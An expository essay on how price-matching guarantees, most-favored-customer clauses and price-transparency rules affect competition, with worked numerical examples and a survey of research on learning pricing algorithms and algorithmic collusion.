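# Price Matching, Most-Favored-Customer Clauses and Price Transparency in Markets with Learning Pricing Algorithms

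## Why sellers cut prices, and which promises can stop them

Retailers promise to match a rival's lower price, suppliers promise a customer that nobody else will get a better deal, and governments make sellers publish their prices or limit how often they may raise them. These measures are meant to protect buyers, but economists have been wary of them since at least the early 1980s because some of them weaken a seller's reason to cut its price. A buyer who is sure of paying no more than anyone else may still pay more than before. Economists study this problem in oligopolies, which are markets with so few sellers that each must consider what the others will do. Firms' growing use of pricing software raises new questions about it. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, cite an estimate that by 2015 algorithms helped to set prices for roughly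 a third of the 1,600 top products on Amazon.

### One round of price setting

Suppose two sellers offer the same product, and each unit costs them 10. A hundred buyers each want one unit and will pay up to 20. The sellers choose whole-number prices simultaneously. All buyers go to the cheaper seller, or split evenly if the prices are equal. Economists call one such round, considered on its own, the stage game.

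If both sellers charge 20, each sells 50 units at a profit of 10 per unit and earns 500. If one charges 19 instead, it sells to all 100 buyers at a profit of 9 per unit and earns 900. Its rival earns nothing and so has an incentive to charge 18. Pricing slightly below a rival to take its customers is called undercutting, and the table shows how much it earns a seller at various starting prices.

| Price both charge | Profit of each seller | Profit from cutting by 1 | Gain from the cut |
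|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 500 | 900 | 400 |
| 15 | 250 | 400 | 150 |
| 13 | 150 | 200 | 50 |
| 12 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 11 | 50 | 0 | −50 |

The gain from undercutting shrinks as the price falls and disappears at 12, where a seller earns 100 whether it shares the market or takes all of it at 11. Undercutting therefore continues until the price is 11 or 12. Both sellers charging 10 is also stable, but only weakly, because neither can gain by changing its price but both earn nothing and would lose nothing by trying 11. *A Critique of Continuous Models in Game Theory* (Hasker, 2026) proves more generally that when prices move in fixed steps, the best reply to any rival price from two steps above cost up to the monopoly price is to go one step lower. Hasker's result has no tie at two steps above cost because buyers in that model purchase more as the price falls, whereas the buyers in this example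 do not.

The competitive price is one at which no seller gains by changing its own price in a single round. Here we take it to be 11. A supracompetitive price is one that stays above the competitive price. Bichler and colleagues point out that when products differ, so that some buyers stick with a seller they prefer, even the competitive price usually lies above cost. Hasker doubts that buyers ever switch as readily as the model assumes, and asks whether anyone would always choose a hot dog at 4.99 over one at 5.00 from the next stand. A small price cut earns less when buyers are less willing to switch.

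### The same market, repeated

Joseph Bertrand, the French mathematician after whom economists name this game, wrote in the 1880s that a seller who undercuts will double his revenue "if his rival lets him do so", in the translation Hasker quotes. The rival cannot respond in a single round, but most markets open again the next day, and he can respond then.

Suppose both sellers charge 20 until one of them cuts its price, and both charge 11 in every round after that. A seller that cuts to 19 earns 900 in that round and 50 in each later round. If neither cuts, each earns 500 every round. Cutting therefore earns a seller an extra 400 once but loses it 450 in every later round.

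Whether that is a good trade depends on the discount factor, written δ, which is the value today of one unit of profit in the next round. A seller with a discount factor of 0.9 treats 100 earned next round as worth 90 now, and 100 earned the round after that as worth 81. Adding up all the rounds, staying at 20 is at least as good as cutting when

$$\frac{500}{1-\delta} \;\geq\; 900 + \frac{50\,\delta}{1-\delta}.$$

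Multiplying through by 1 − δ gives 500 ≥ 900 − 850δ, so the price of 20 holds when δ is at least 400/850, or about 0.47. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) get a threshold of one half in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission. In their model, a seller can take almost all the profit by undercutting slightly, and the price war that follows leaves no profit.

The threat must also be believable. Ivaldi and colleagues say the punishment must cost the price cutter enough to deter the cut, and carrying it out must be in the other sellers' own interest. A price of 11 meets the second requirement because neither seller can gain by charging a different price.

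Sellers' discount factors are almost always above 0.47, so impatience hardly ever keeps prices down. For a seller that can borrow and lend freely, Ivaldi and colleagues equate the discount factor with 1/(1 + R), where R is the interest rate per round. A discount factor of 0.47 then corresponds to interest of about 112% per round. At 10% interest a year, a seller that revises its prices once a year has a discount factor of 0.91. Bichler and colleagues note that by 2018 the average product price on Amazon reportedly changed every ten minutes. With rounds that short, the same annual interest rate gives a discount factor of about 0.999998.

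With three sellers, the threshold rises to about 0.65, because each seller gives up a smaller share of the high-price profit by cutting and takes customers from two rivals. With two sellers, if the rival notices the cut only after two rounds, the cutter collects 900 twice and the threshold rises to about 0.69. The calculation shows when a price of 20 can last, but it doesn't predict that sellers will charge 20. Two sellers that charge 11 in every round are also doing the best they can against each other, however patient they are, and a discount factor high enough to support 20 also supports every whole-number price between 11 and 20. Ivaldi and colleagues concede that theory offers little guidance on whether a given industry will settle on a high price, or on which one.

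In the high-price outcome, which economists call tacit collusion, sellers keep prices high by reacting to one another, without any agreement. The name is slightly misleading because the sellers need not communicate or collude in the legal sense, and Ivaldi and colleagues think "tacit coordination" would suit lawyers better. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) notes that such coordination is generally lawful when it arises without communication. This is one reason to examine closely the contract terms and rules surrounding it, which authorities can sometimes act against when they cannot act against the prices themselves.

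### What a promise can change

A facilitating practice is a contract term, habit or rule that makes it easier for rivals to sustain high prices. In the example, it is anything that lowers the threshold of 0.47.

Salop (1982), in *Practices That (Credibly) Facilitate Oligopoly Coordination*, separates two ways of doing this. Some practices spread information, so that a cut stays hidden for less time. Others change the profits themselves. To isolate the second effect Salop imagines two firms that earn 100 each at a high price, while a firm that cuts alone earns 140. Each then signs a contract with an outsider and agrees to pay 50 whenever it makes a cut that its rival does not match. A lone cut now yields 90, less than the 100 from staying put, and the high price is stable even in a single round. In the 10-to-20 market any penalty above 400 would have the same effect. (The competitive price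 has to be read off the market *without* the penalty; otherwise 20 would become "competitive" by virtue of the very device that props it up.)

No firm would sign such a contract openly. Ordinary promises to customers can do similar work, and so can some public rules.

A **price-matching guarantee** is a seller's promise to charge a buyer no more than a rival's lower price. It protects buyers against overpaying and lets them spend less time shopping around. The guarantee reduces a rival's gain from cutting its price, because buyers who can claim 19 from their present seller have no need to switch. It can also make price cuts more visible. Salop observes that some clauses of this type require a customer to report the rival's offer to benefit, so the seller learns of discounts it might have missed.

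With a **most-favored-customer clause**, a seller promises a buyer any lower price it gives to another buyer. This protects the buyer against having bought too early or bargained badly, but it also makes price cuts more expensive for the seller. If the seller in the example has made this promise to 50 earlier customers who paid 20, cutting the price to 19 means paying 50 in refunds. With 400 such customers, the refunds would cancel the whole first-round gain. In its note for the OECD's *Roundtable on Facilitating Practices in Oligopolies* (2007), a meeting of competition officials from mostly rich countries, the United States called these clauses probably benign under most ordinary circumstances. It saw cause for study only where, at a minimum, most manufacturers in an industry and many of their customers use them routinely.

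Governments can also impose a **transparency mandate**, a legal duty to publish prices or report them to a public database. In the example, a mandate has two opposing effects. The gain of 400 assumed that every buyer knows both prices. If only half of the rival's customers notice the cut, the cutter sells 75 units, earns 675 and gains 175, so publication makes cutting more attractive. But publication also lets the rival see the cut at once instead of two rounds later, which lowers the threshold from 0.69 to 0.47 and makes cutting less attractive. The United States told the OECD that what helps buyers compare offers can also help sellers monitor one another. Arithmetic alone cannot establish which effect is larger in a real market.

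Some rules limit when sellers can change their prices. According to Rhein-Zeitung's *Spritpreise* (2026), German petrol stations have been allowed to raise prices only once a day, at noon, since April 2026. Drivers now know when to fill up. If a station cuts its price at one o'clock, a rival can respond within minutes, but neither can return to the old price until noon the next day. According to ntv's *Wird die 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen wieder abgeschafft?* (2026), the hoped-for fall in petrol and diesel prices did not happen, and by September the Bundesrat, the chamber of the German state governments, was debating whether to abolish the rule.

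Public rules bind everyone, but buyers can refuse private promises, and they still accept ones that help keep prices up. Salop argues that they do so because the benefit and the harm fall on different people. Each buyer values the protection and has almost no influence on the general price level, so it makes sense for that buyer to accept the clause. But the clause also weakens the seller's incentive to discount, which hurts all the other buyers. Salop calls this a free-rider effect in reverse, and it gets worse as the number of buyers grows. A buyer that competes with other buyers may even welcome the harm, because a clause that discourages discounts to its competitors keeps their costs up. A promise's popularity with buyers is therefore poor evidence that it lowers prices.

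### When the sellers are learning programs

The analysis so far assumed that sellers know what buyers will pay, foresee the price war and weigh it against the gain from cutting prices. A learning seller is a program that sets a firm's prices and adjusts them according to the profits it observes, and it can work without such knowledge or foresight. Q-learning, the method researchers have studied most, keeps a running estimate of the long-run profit of each price in each situation. A promise or threat therefore affects such a program only through the profits its prices earn.

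The promises may discourage price cuts even if the programs use trial and error and have no plan to keep prices high. A program that cuts its price from 20 to 19, attracts none of its rival's customers and earns less profit learns not to cut, without needing foresight. The promises could instead be harmless because there is no such plan for them to support, but this is no more plausible.

Even without promises, the outcome depends on how the programs learn. In *Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners*, Maiti, Liu and colleagues (2026) analyse the same kind of market, with prices in steps and all sales going to the cheapest seller. They measure learning by regret, the extra profit a seller would have earned with the best alternative pricing rule, given what rivals charged. They prove that two programs can keep prices high even when neither would have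 done noticeably better with any single fixed price. If the programs also could not have gained by replacing each price they used with another, prices fall almost to cost. In the 10-to-20 market, this stricter standard caps each seller's average profit at 100 a round, compared with 500 at the high price. Maiti and colleagues add that not every program meeting the weaker, fixed-price standard will keep prices high.

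A regulator also cannot wait for programs to compete prices down. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (2026) examines firms that choose how fast their programs adapt, when those programs follow simple one-round rules and are certain to reach a competitive price eventually. Its results imply that simple rules and eventual competitive pricing are not enough to prevent supracompetitive prices.

If learning sellers sometimes compete hard and sometimes do not, a promise or rule that modestly changes their profits could make them compete more or less. Do price matching, most-favored-customer clauses, published prices and limits on price rises still help buyers when the sellers are learning programs?

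## How pricing programs learn to charge high prices

The answer depends partly on how learning programs come to charge high prices. In simulations, some do so because they have learned that the rival will respond to a price cut in a way that costs them money, and others because they never learn that a cut would be profitable.

### One update of a Q-learning program

A Q-learning program uses a table to choose prices. The 10-to-20 market has 11 possible prices, so a program that remembers what both sellers charged last round has 121 possible situations, or states. The table has a row for each state and a column for each price, which makes 1,331 cells. Each cell holds an estimate, written Q, of the total discounted profit from charging that price in that state and then choosing the price with the highest estimate in every later round.

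In each round the program looks up its state *s*, usually charges the price *p* with the highest estimate in that row, and observes its profit π and the new state *s′*. It then revises the one cell it has just used:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,p) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,p) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{p'} Q_{\text{old}}(s',p')\right]$$

The learning rate α determines how much new experience replaces old, and δ is the discount factor. The term with "max" is the highest estimate in the row for the new state.

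Suppose both sellers charged 20 last round, and one program now tries 19 while its rival stays at 20. The program earns 900. Let α be 0.15 and δ be 0.9, let the old estimate for this cut be 4,000, and let the best estimate in the new state be 3,000. The new estimate is

$$0.85 \times 4{,}000 + 0.15 \times (900 + 0.9 \times 3{,}000) = 3{,}940.$$

The estimate falls even though the program has just earned 900 instead of 500, because the best estimate in the next state is low. If that best estimate had been 5,000, the value of charging 20 together forever, the same cut would have raised the estimate to 4,210. Low profits after earlier cuts reduce the estimates for the states that follow a cut, and the update after the next cut then reduces the estimate for the cut itself. A rival's retaliation can therefore affect the program's prices even though the program does not plan ahead or model its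 rival.

A program that always charged the price that looked best would never correct a cell that started too low. Designers therefore make the program explore by choosing a price at random some of the time, and they usually have it explore less over time. Under mild conditions, a single Q-learning program in an unchanging environment will eventually find the best policy. Two programs in the same market have no such guarantee, because each one's environment changes as the other learns. Most of the evidence therefore comes from simulation.

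### Two programs in one market

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports the simulations that most later work builds on or disputes. Two programs sell similar but not identical products, each costing 1 to make. The competitive price is about 1.47, and a single owner of both products would charge about 1.92. Each program chooses among 15 prices covering slightly more than that range, and has a one-round memory and a discount factor of 0.95. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each of 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed. A session ended once neither program's preferred price in any state had changed for 100,000 rounds.

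They measured the outcome as a share of the possible extra profit:

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{average profit} - \text{competitive profit}}{\text{monopoly profit} - \text{competitive profit}}$$

Across the settings, Δ averaged between 70% and 90%, and it was 85% in the setting studied most closely. *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022), which disputes much of the interpretation of these results, calculates that monopoly prices in this market bring 51% more profit than competitive ones. A Δ of 85% therefore means profits about 43% above the competitive level.

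The programs might have charged high prices only because they had overlooked a profitable cut. To test this, Calvano and colleagues took pairs that had finished learning, forced one program to cut its price for a single round and then let both follow what they had learned. Where both had been charging 1.78, the other program responded by cutting its price about 13%, to roughly 1.54. Prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven rounds. The forced cut reduced the cutter's profit in more than 95% of cases, and from a starting price of 1.78 the average loss was 3–4% of discounted profit. After a small forced cut, both programs went even lower in the next round, which fits what economists call punishment and would not happen if the system were just drifting back to its resting point.

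The punishment is milder than the permanent price war in the previous section's calculation. Permanent price wars never appeared in these simulations. Calvano and colleagues explain that a program that explores will sooner or later cut its price by accident, and a permanent war would then trap both sellers at low prices.

The researchers also removed the conditions that make punishment possible. When they lowered the discount factor to 0.35, so that later losses counted for little, Δ fell to 16%, and rounding to the available prices could account for up to 12 points of that. Programs with no memory of past prices also priced close to the competitive level. Adding sellers weakened the effect, but Δ was still 64% with three programs and 56% with four. With identical products, as in the 10-to-20 market, Δ was still above 77%.

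Simultaneous pricing may be unrealistic for software that can change a price at any moment. *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion* (Klein, 2018) instead models two sellers of an identical product who take turns setting prices, so each price stands for two rounds. Each seller's program bases its price only on the rival's current price. With seven possible prices, 667 of 1,000 runs ended with profits above the competitive benchmark and each program's pricing rule a best reply to the other's. In 241 of those runs, both sellers charged the price that maximises joint profit. When one program in these 241 runs was forced to cut its price, prices spiralled downward before jumping back up, and the program that made the cut lost more profit in the spiral than it gained from the cut.

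With 25 possible prices, the programs mostly cycled through prices instead of settling on a fixed one. They undercut each other in small steps until one raised its price sharply, and then the undercutting began again. Within a run, the same program always made the costly jump, and the other benefited. Such cycles are rarely an equilibrium, because one program could do better with a different rule, but they kept average profits above the competitive benchmark. Klein points out that petrol prices often follow a similar pattern.

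### High prices without punishment

A program can also charge a high price because it has never learned what a lower one would earn. The paper *Learning to Charge More* proves that this can happen to Q-learning programs that experiment for a fixed number of rounds and then always charge the price they estimate will earn the most. Suppose two such programs start with an estimate of zero for every price and, by chance, both charge 20 in every experimental round. Their estimates for 20 grow towards 5,000, while their estimates for 19 stay at zero because neither program has tried it. After the experiments end, both charge 20 forever, so neither corrects its estimate for 19.

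That exact run of luck is rare. With two sellers and 11 prices, the lower bound that *Learning to Charge More* proves for the chance of lock-in is at most about 1 in 14,600. But the bound covers only one of the many paths to a locked-in price, and the paper does not estimate how often lock-in occurs. The proof shows that chance in the experimental phase can fix the outcome, but it also works for a price of 11, so it gives no reason to expect the high price in particular.

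A price-matching guarantee could change the behaviour of a program that keeps trying price cuts, but it would not affect one that has stopped trying them.

Many firms use a simpler method than Q-learning. They fit a demand curve to their own past prices and sales, charge the price that looks most profitable on that curve, add the resulting sales to their data and repeat. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) studies sellers whose curves leave out rivals' prices. In its numerical example, a seller's sales equal 1 minus its own price plus half its rival's price, and production costs nothing. The competitive price is 2/3, and the price that maximises joint profit is 1.

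Suppose a seller raises its price by 0.1. If the rival's price varies independently, the seller's sales fall by 0.1 on average. If the rival's price always rises by the same amount, sales fall by only 0.05, because some of the rival's customers switch to the seller. In this second case, a program that ignores the rival's price underestimates how sensitive buyers are to price. It fits the curve "sales = 1 − half my price", on which the most profitable price is 1, the monopoly price.

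The sellers' prices need not be correlated at the start. In the model, each seller first sets prices randomly and independently. Baek and colleagues prove that prices end up above the competitive level whenever every seller's average starting price is above its best reply to the others' average, or every seller's is below. All the sellers then move in the same direction, which creates the correlation that misleads them. Lower starting prices can therefore lead to higher final prices. Identical sellers that start just above the competitive price stay roughly where they are, while those that start below it climb together and overshoot, reaching the monopoly price in the limiting case of very small random variation and a very long run.

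Prices rise quickly by this route. Baek and colleagues also simulated 801 rental homes, treating each as a separate firm and using demand estimates based on the Boston market. When average starting rents were 20% above or below the competitive benchmark, most homes had rents above it within five rounds of the end of the random phase, and most of the increase came within 50 rounds. Rents stayed closest to the benchmark when they started near it. The simulation uses Boston's actual rents as the competitive benchmark, so its results are not evidence of whether Boston's landlords overcharge.

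Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, are less pessimistic about sellers that ignore their rivals, because the sellers in their model keep experimenting. If each seller keeps randomly varying its price by a steady amount, this independent variation eventually outweighs any common movement, and prices converge to the competitive level. If the experiments fade too quickly, prices can settle near the competitive level, near the monopoly level or anywhere between. Each of these three outcomes occurred once in three simulated runs with identical settings.

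Random prices cost firms revenue, but Wu and Zeevi argue that competition pushes firms to keep experimenting. The seller whose prices vary most learns its demand well enough to price nearly optimally, while the others generally go on losing money, so each has a reason to vary its prices more. Alternatively, a seller can include rivals' prices in its demand model. Such a seller earns strictly more than one that ignores them, and when all sellers do this, prices again converge to the competitive level. But these sellers maximise only the next round's revenue, so the result doesn't cover programs like those of Calvano and colleagues, which also see their rivals' prices but take into account what happens after a price cut.

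### How much weight the simulations can bear

Slow training is the most obvious weakness of the Q-learning results. In a typical setting, the programs of Calvano and colleagues took 850,000 rounds on average to settle, which is about 16 years at one price change every ten minutes. The researchers reply that profits begin to rise long before learning is complete, and that firms could train their programs in a simulated market first. They tested the second idea by pairing trained programs with new rivals. Δ dropped from 85% to about 20%, so most of what a program had learned was specific to its old rival. It then recovered to somewhat below its old level in less than a tenth of the original training time. Training in advance therefore saves time, but a program still has to relearn how to sustain high prices when it meets a new rival, and a real market may differ from the simulated one in other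 ways too.

den Boer and colleagues argue that the slowness is built into the method. They reduce the market to two prices, competitive and monopoly, which leaves only 256 possible pairs of strategies, few enough to check one by one. High prices are an equilibrium under two of these pairs. In one, both programs answer a cut with a single round of low prices and then return to the high price. In the other, a single cut leads to low prices for ever.

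The forgiving pair becomes an equilibrium only after random choices have fallen below about 29% of rounds. Before that, the rival acts randomly too often for keeping the price high to bring enough reward. Even then, both programs have to try the high price by chance at nearly the same time, while random choices are becoming rarer. In 1,000 simulated runs, 41% ended with the forgiving pair, 2.4% with the unforgiving one and 3.6% with both programs always charging the low price. The remaining 53% ended with strategies that were not best replies to each other. When random choices faded ten times faster, the share of runs ending in either of the two high-price pairs fell from 46% to 16%, and at a hundred times faster it was 1%.

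They also show that prices can dip and recover after a forced cut even when the strategies are not collusive, so this pattern does not prove punishment. They find that Q-learning can earn much less than a simple alternative, which makes it doubtful that a firm would choose Q-learning.

The critique weakens the explanation for the high prices more than the finding that prices were high. Calvano and colleagues had themselves reported that only about half the sessions in their main setting ended with mutual best replies, although the programs gave up on average just 0.2% of their profit by replying imperfectly. A market with two possible prices is also very different from one with 15. Buyers pay the same whatever the explanation, but it affects how long the high prices last. A firm that installs a better program can take its rival's customers if prices are high because the programs missed a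 profitable price cut, but it may find cuts unprofitable if prices are high because rivals retaliate.

Whether programs learn to charge high prices also depends on the algorithm. Den Boer and colleagues cite work by Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov in which more sophisticated algorithms moved towards competitive prices. They also cite Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, who found competitive prices when programs updated their estimates for prices they had not charged as well as for the one they had. Bandit algorithms learn what each price earns without tracking the state of the market. Baek and colleagues cite proofs that some of these converge to the competitive price, while others synchronize with an identical rival and keep prices high. Calvano and colleagues leave open what happens when rivals use different kinds of program.

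These results show that learning programs collude in some cases but not in others. Even critics such as den Boer and colleagues write that it should certainly be possible to build a pricing algorithm that performs well and learns to collude.

### Language models as sellers

The objection about training time is weaker when a large language model sets the prices, because the model is already trained on text and can work from written instructions and a record of past results. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had language models set prices in simulated markets with a few sellers. The models quickly reached prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude. Seemingly harmless changes in the wording of the instructions substantially changed how high prices went, and concern about avoiding price wars was part of the explanation.

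Giving a pricing program written instructions is closer to how a small firm might automate its pricing than using a table of 3,375 cells. It also makes the outcome harder to predict from economic conditions alone, since two firms with the same costs and customers may write different instructions. A test of a price-matching guarantee among such sellers would have to vary the wording of the instructions as well as the guarantee.

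### German petrol stations

Simulations cannot establish what pricing software does in actual markets, and firms seldom disclose what they use. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu therefore used sudden changes in pricing behaviour to infer which German petrol stations had adopted such software between 2016 and 2019, and when. They corrected for the possibility that stations that adopt may differ from those that don't. According to Klein's summary of the 2020 version of the study, margins rose after adoption at stations with local competitors, and by an average of 28% where two competing stations had both adopted. A margin excludes taxes and the wholesale cost, so the price at the pump would rise by far less than 28%. For example, a station that had kept 10 cents a litre would now keep 12.8.

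*Learning to Charge More* reports that the published version, from 2024, found higher margins only in markets with more than one station. If the software had merely helped stations judge what drivers would pay, stations without competitors should have gained too. The pattern suggests that the software weakened competition. The gains also appeared gradually, as one would expect if the programs needed time to learn.

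However, the researchers could not inspect the software. Their data could be explained by programs that retaliated against price cuts, had stopped experimenting, or had misread demand because they ignored a nearby competing station.

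## Price matching: how the promise removes the gain from undercutting

A price-matching guarantee can make undercutting unprofitable within a single round, before rivals can retaliate. George Hay and Steven Salop made this argument in the early 1980s. Edlin (1997) presented it to antitrust lawyers in *Do Guaranteed-Low-Price Policies Guarantee High Prices*, warning that guaranteeing low prices is "a good substitute for actually having low prices".

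### Two sellers that match

Suppose both sellers in the 10-to-20 market promise to match, and buyers can claim the lower price at no cost. Both post 20, and then one cuts to 19. The rival's 50 customers stay with the rival and claim the price of 19, so the seller that cut still sells only 50 units and earns 450. It would have earned 500 by staying at 20, or 900 from the cut if the rival had made no promise.

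The same reasoning covers every pair of prices. All buyers pay the lowest posted price, *m*, and they split evenly because neither seller is cheaper. Each seller therefore earns

$$50 \times (m - 10).$$

Both sellers have the same profit whatever they post, so their interests coincide completely. Neither can gain at the other's expense.

If both sellers post the same price, anywhere from 11 to 20, neither can gain by changing it. A seller that posts less lowers *m* and earns less. A seller that posts more still has to match, so *m* and its profit stay the same. Dropping the guarantee doesn't help either, because a seller without one loses all its customers if it posts more, and its rival still matches if it posts less. Every common price from 11 to 20 is therefore an equilibrium of the stage game. *The Welfare Losses From Price Matching Policies* (Edlin and Emch, 1997) proves a similar result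 for a market that new sellers can enter. Sellers can sustain 20 without patience or the threat of a price war, because a cut reduces the seller's profit at once.

With so many equilibria, sellers may not end up at 20. One reason they might is that posting 20 is never worse than posting any other price. If the rival posts 15, for example, *m* cannot exceed 15. Posting 20 keeps it at 15, while posting less than 15 lowers it. But a seller facing that rival earns 250 whether it posts 15, 17 or 20, so it has no positive reason to raise its price first.

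Poorly informed buyers give a price-matching seller a reason to post a price above its rival's. Suppose the rival charges 15, each unit costs the seller 10, and 10 of the seller's 50 customers don't know the rival's price. If the seller posts 20, those 10 pay 20 and the other 40 claim 15, so its profit is 100 + 200 = 300, compared with 250 if it posts 15. Edlin and Emch prove that a few such buyers are enough to make the high price the only equilibrium in their model.

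Guarantees also make it safer to raise prices. Without them, a seller that raises its price from 11 to 20 alone loses all its profit of 50 while its rival's profit doubles, so each would rather wait for the other. With them, the seller keeps its customers by matching the rival's price of 11 until the rival follows. Salop points out that the rival then sets the price for both firms and has no reason to delay its own increase.

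This argument holds for any number of sellers, although the number matters a great deal for ordinary tacit collusion. Corcoran (2003) imagines ten firms that each sell ten units at 25, with a unit cost of 19, in *Guaranteeing High Prices by Guaranteeing the Lowest Price*. A firm that cuts its price to 24 raises its profit from 60 to at least 500 if it can serve the whole market. If all ten firms match prices, the same cut reduces its profit to 50.

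New competitors may not bring prices down either. In Edlin and Emch's model, entrants match prices too, and they keep arriving until their costs use up the profit. If each seller in the 10-to-20 market had to spend 200 a round on premises, five sellers could each serve 20 buyers at a price of 20 and break even. Buyers would still pay 20, and the sellers would spend 1,000 on premises when one shop could serve everyone. Edlin and Emch calculate that universal price matching in American wholesale gasoline, with annual sales of about $79 billion, could cost society $30 billion a year, compared with $11.5 billion for a monopoly. They describe this as a worst case, since sellers who cannot win customers on price may offer better quality instead. Salop, by contrast, expects a guarantee to keep entrants out, because it commits the established seller to matching their prices.

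Price matching can remove the gain from undercutting without any agreement between sellers. Edlin therefore thinks it is hard to challenge under American price-fixing law, and proposes that courts look at the agreement between the seller and the buyer.

### When claiming takes effort

The proof assumed that claiming a price match takes no time or effort. In practice a buyer may have to find the rival's advertisement, track down a manager and wait while the shop checks it. *Hassle Costs* (Hviid and Shaffer, 1999) shows that the result depends heavily on this assumption.

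Suppose claiming a price match takes effort that the buyer values at 0.10, called a hassle cost. When one seller cuts its price to 19, the other's customers can claim the match at a total cost of 19.10 or buy from the cutter for 19. They all switch, and the cutter earns 900, as if there were no guarantee. Hviid and Shaffer prove that when sellers are alike, guarantees cannot support any price increase if there is a hassle cost, however small.

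Their result doesn't require buyers to be indifferent between sellers. Trost (2016) explains why in an early draft, *Price-Matching Guarantees of Price Leaders*. If a seller cuts its price by less than the hassle cost of claiming a match, no buyer makes a claim, so the cut attracts as many customers as it would without the guarantee. Bigger cuts would trigger claims, but from any price above the competitive level, each seller gains by slightly undercutting the other.

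This argument holds only if sellers can change prices in very small steps, and it is weaker if some buyers don't mind claiming the match. Suppose *k* of the 100 buyers avoid claiming and the rest do it freely. A seller that cuts its price then wins only *k*/2 customers from its rival. With whole-number prices, cutting from 20 to 19 earns 9 × (50 + *k*/2), which exceeds 500 only if *k* is at least 12. The table gives the highest price at which neither seller gains from a cut.

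| Buyers who avoid claiming | Highest stable price, steps of 1 | Highest stable price, steps of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 20 | 10.11 |
| 20 | 16 | 10.06 |
| 50 | 13 | 10.03 |
| 100 | 12 | 10.02 |

Dugar and Sorensen (2006) note in their laboratory study, *Hassle Costs, Price-Matching Guarantees and Price Competition*, that an arbitrarily small number of buyers with hassle costs may completely undermine collusion. In this market, that holds when prices move in cents but not when they move in whole units. Simulated pricing programs often choose among only 7 or 15 prices, so guarantees could look more harmful in simulations than they would be in shops.

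Sellers can also remove the hassle of claiming a refund, or compensate customers for it. Edlin and Emch describe Tweeter, a New England electronics chain that checked rivals' prices after each sale and sent refunds automatically, and a Berkeley record shop that gave claimants a free slice of pizza. In 1997 they predicted that firms would use software to search the web for the lowest price for a customer. Shell's German petrol stations have done something similar since 2015. According to Pollak (2017), in *Do Price-Matching Guarantees with Markups Facilitate Tacit Collusion?*, customers register once, and Shell then checks local prices at each purchase and charges at most 2 cents a litre more than the cheapest rival. Hviid and Shaffer's result implies that such automatic guarantees are the most concerning for competition.

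The discussion paper *Price–matching Guarantees in the Age of Algorithms* reaches the opposite conclusion, that guarantees support high prices only if hassle costs are high enough. But high prices in that paper depend on firms retaliating in later rounds, whereas Hviid and Shaffer ask whether a price cut is immediately profitable.

### Who promises, and who prices first

Suppose only one of two identical sellers promises to match the other's price, and both post a price of 20 at the same time. The seller without a guarantee gains nothing by undercutting. But the seller with the guarantee can cut its price to 19 and take every customer, because its rival hasn't promised to match. The high price therefore holds only if both sellers make the promise.

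One seller's guarantee is enough to remove the other's gain from undercutting if the seller that gives it also posts its price first. If it posts 20, the other seller earns 500 by posting 20 and 450 by posting 19. Pollak proves a version of this for a guarantee like Shell's, showing that the two sellers' average price is the monopoly price as long as the permitted markup is below a threshold.

Trost finds that the hassle-cost result also depends on the order in which shops set prices. He models a street with a shop at each end and buyers spread evenly between them. The product costs nothing to make, each buyer values it at, say, 4, and walking the whole street costs 1. The competitive price is then 1, and a cartel would charge 3.50. If a claim costs 0.20 and the shops set prices simultaneously, guarantees have no effect and both charge 1. If one shop posts its price first and offers a guarantee,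 it charges 3.60 and the other charges 3.40. The second shop gains customers by going 0.20 lower, but any further cut would trigger claims and win no more customers. Without the guarantee, the first shop would charge 1.50 and the second 1.25. With these numbers, Trost's formula implies that the guarantee keeps prices high until claiming costs about 0.71.

Real sellers rarely post prices at the same time, so hassle costs protect buyers less reliably than the simultaneous model suggests. But this holds only if the first shop also keeps its price fixed for a while. If it could reprice a minute later, it would want to charge well below 3.40.

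Sellers with different costs do not have identical interests. In John Logan and Randall Lutter's 1989 model of this case, as Pollak summarises it, only the high-cost seller's guarantee can raise prices, and that seller offers one only if the cost difference is small. The demand curve from the previous section, where sales equal 1 minus a seller's own price plus half its rival's, can illustrate both findings. If one seller's unit cost is 0, the other's is 0.20, and they set prices simultaneously, the competitive prices are about 0.69 and 0.77.

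If only the low-cost seller promises to match, prices don't change, because it is already cheaper. If only the high-cost seller promises, the low-cost seller can no longer attract customers by being cheaper, so it raises its price and both end up at 0.80. If the high-cost seller's unit cost is instead 0.90, the competitive prices are about 0.79 and 1.15, and a guarantee would bring both to 1.00. The high-cost seller's margin would shrink from 0.25 to 0.10, and the extra sales would not make up for it, so this seller does better without the promise.

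Hviid and Shaffer find that when firms' costs differ, guarantees can also raise prices even if claiming is a nuisance, but only to well below the level that maximises joint profit. In the example with costs of 0 and 0.20, the competitive prices differ by 0.08. If claiming costs a customer more than that, nobody claims and the guarantee has no effect, as Edlin and Emch explain. If it costs 0.04, the prices are about 0.75 and 0.79, whereas a cartel would charge 1.00 and 1.10.

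### Promises to beat a rival's price

Some retailers promise to go below a rival's price. Corcoran quotes the electronics chain Circuit City, which offered to beat a lower advertised price by 10% of the difference. This promise can have the opposite effect from price matching, even though it looks like a stronger version of it.

Suppose the rival posts 20 and promises to match any lower *posted* price. A seller can post 21 and promise to beat any lower price by 1. Its buyers pay 19, but its posted price is 21, so the rival's customers cannot claim a match. The seller takes the whole market and earns 900. Hviid and Shaffer, and later Kenneth Corts in separate work, showed that this kind of undercutting brings prices back to the competitive level.

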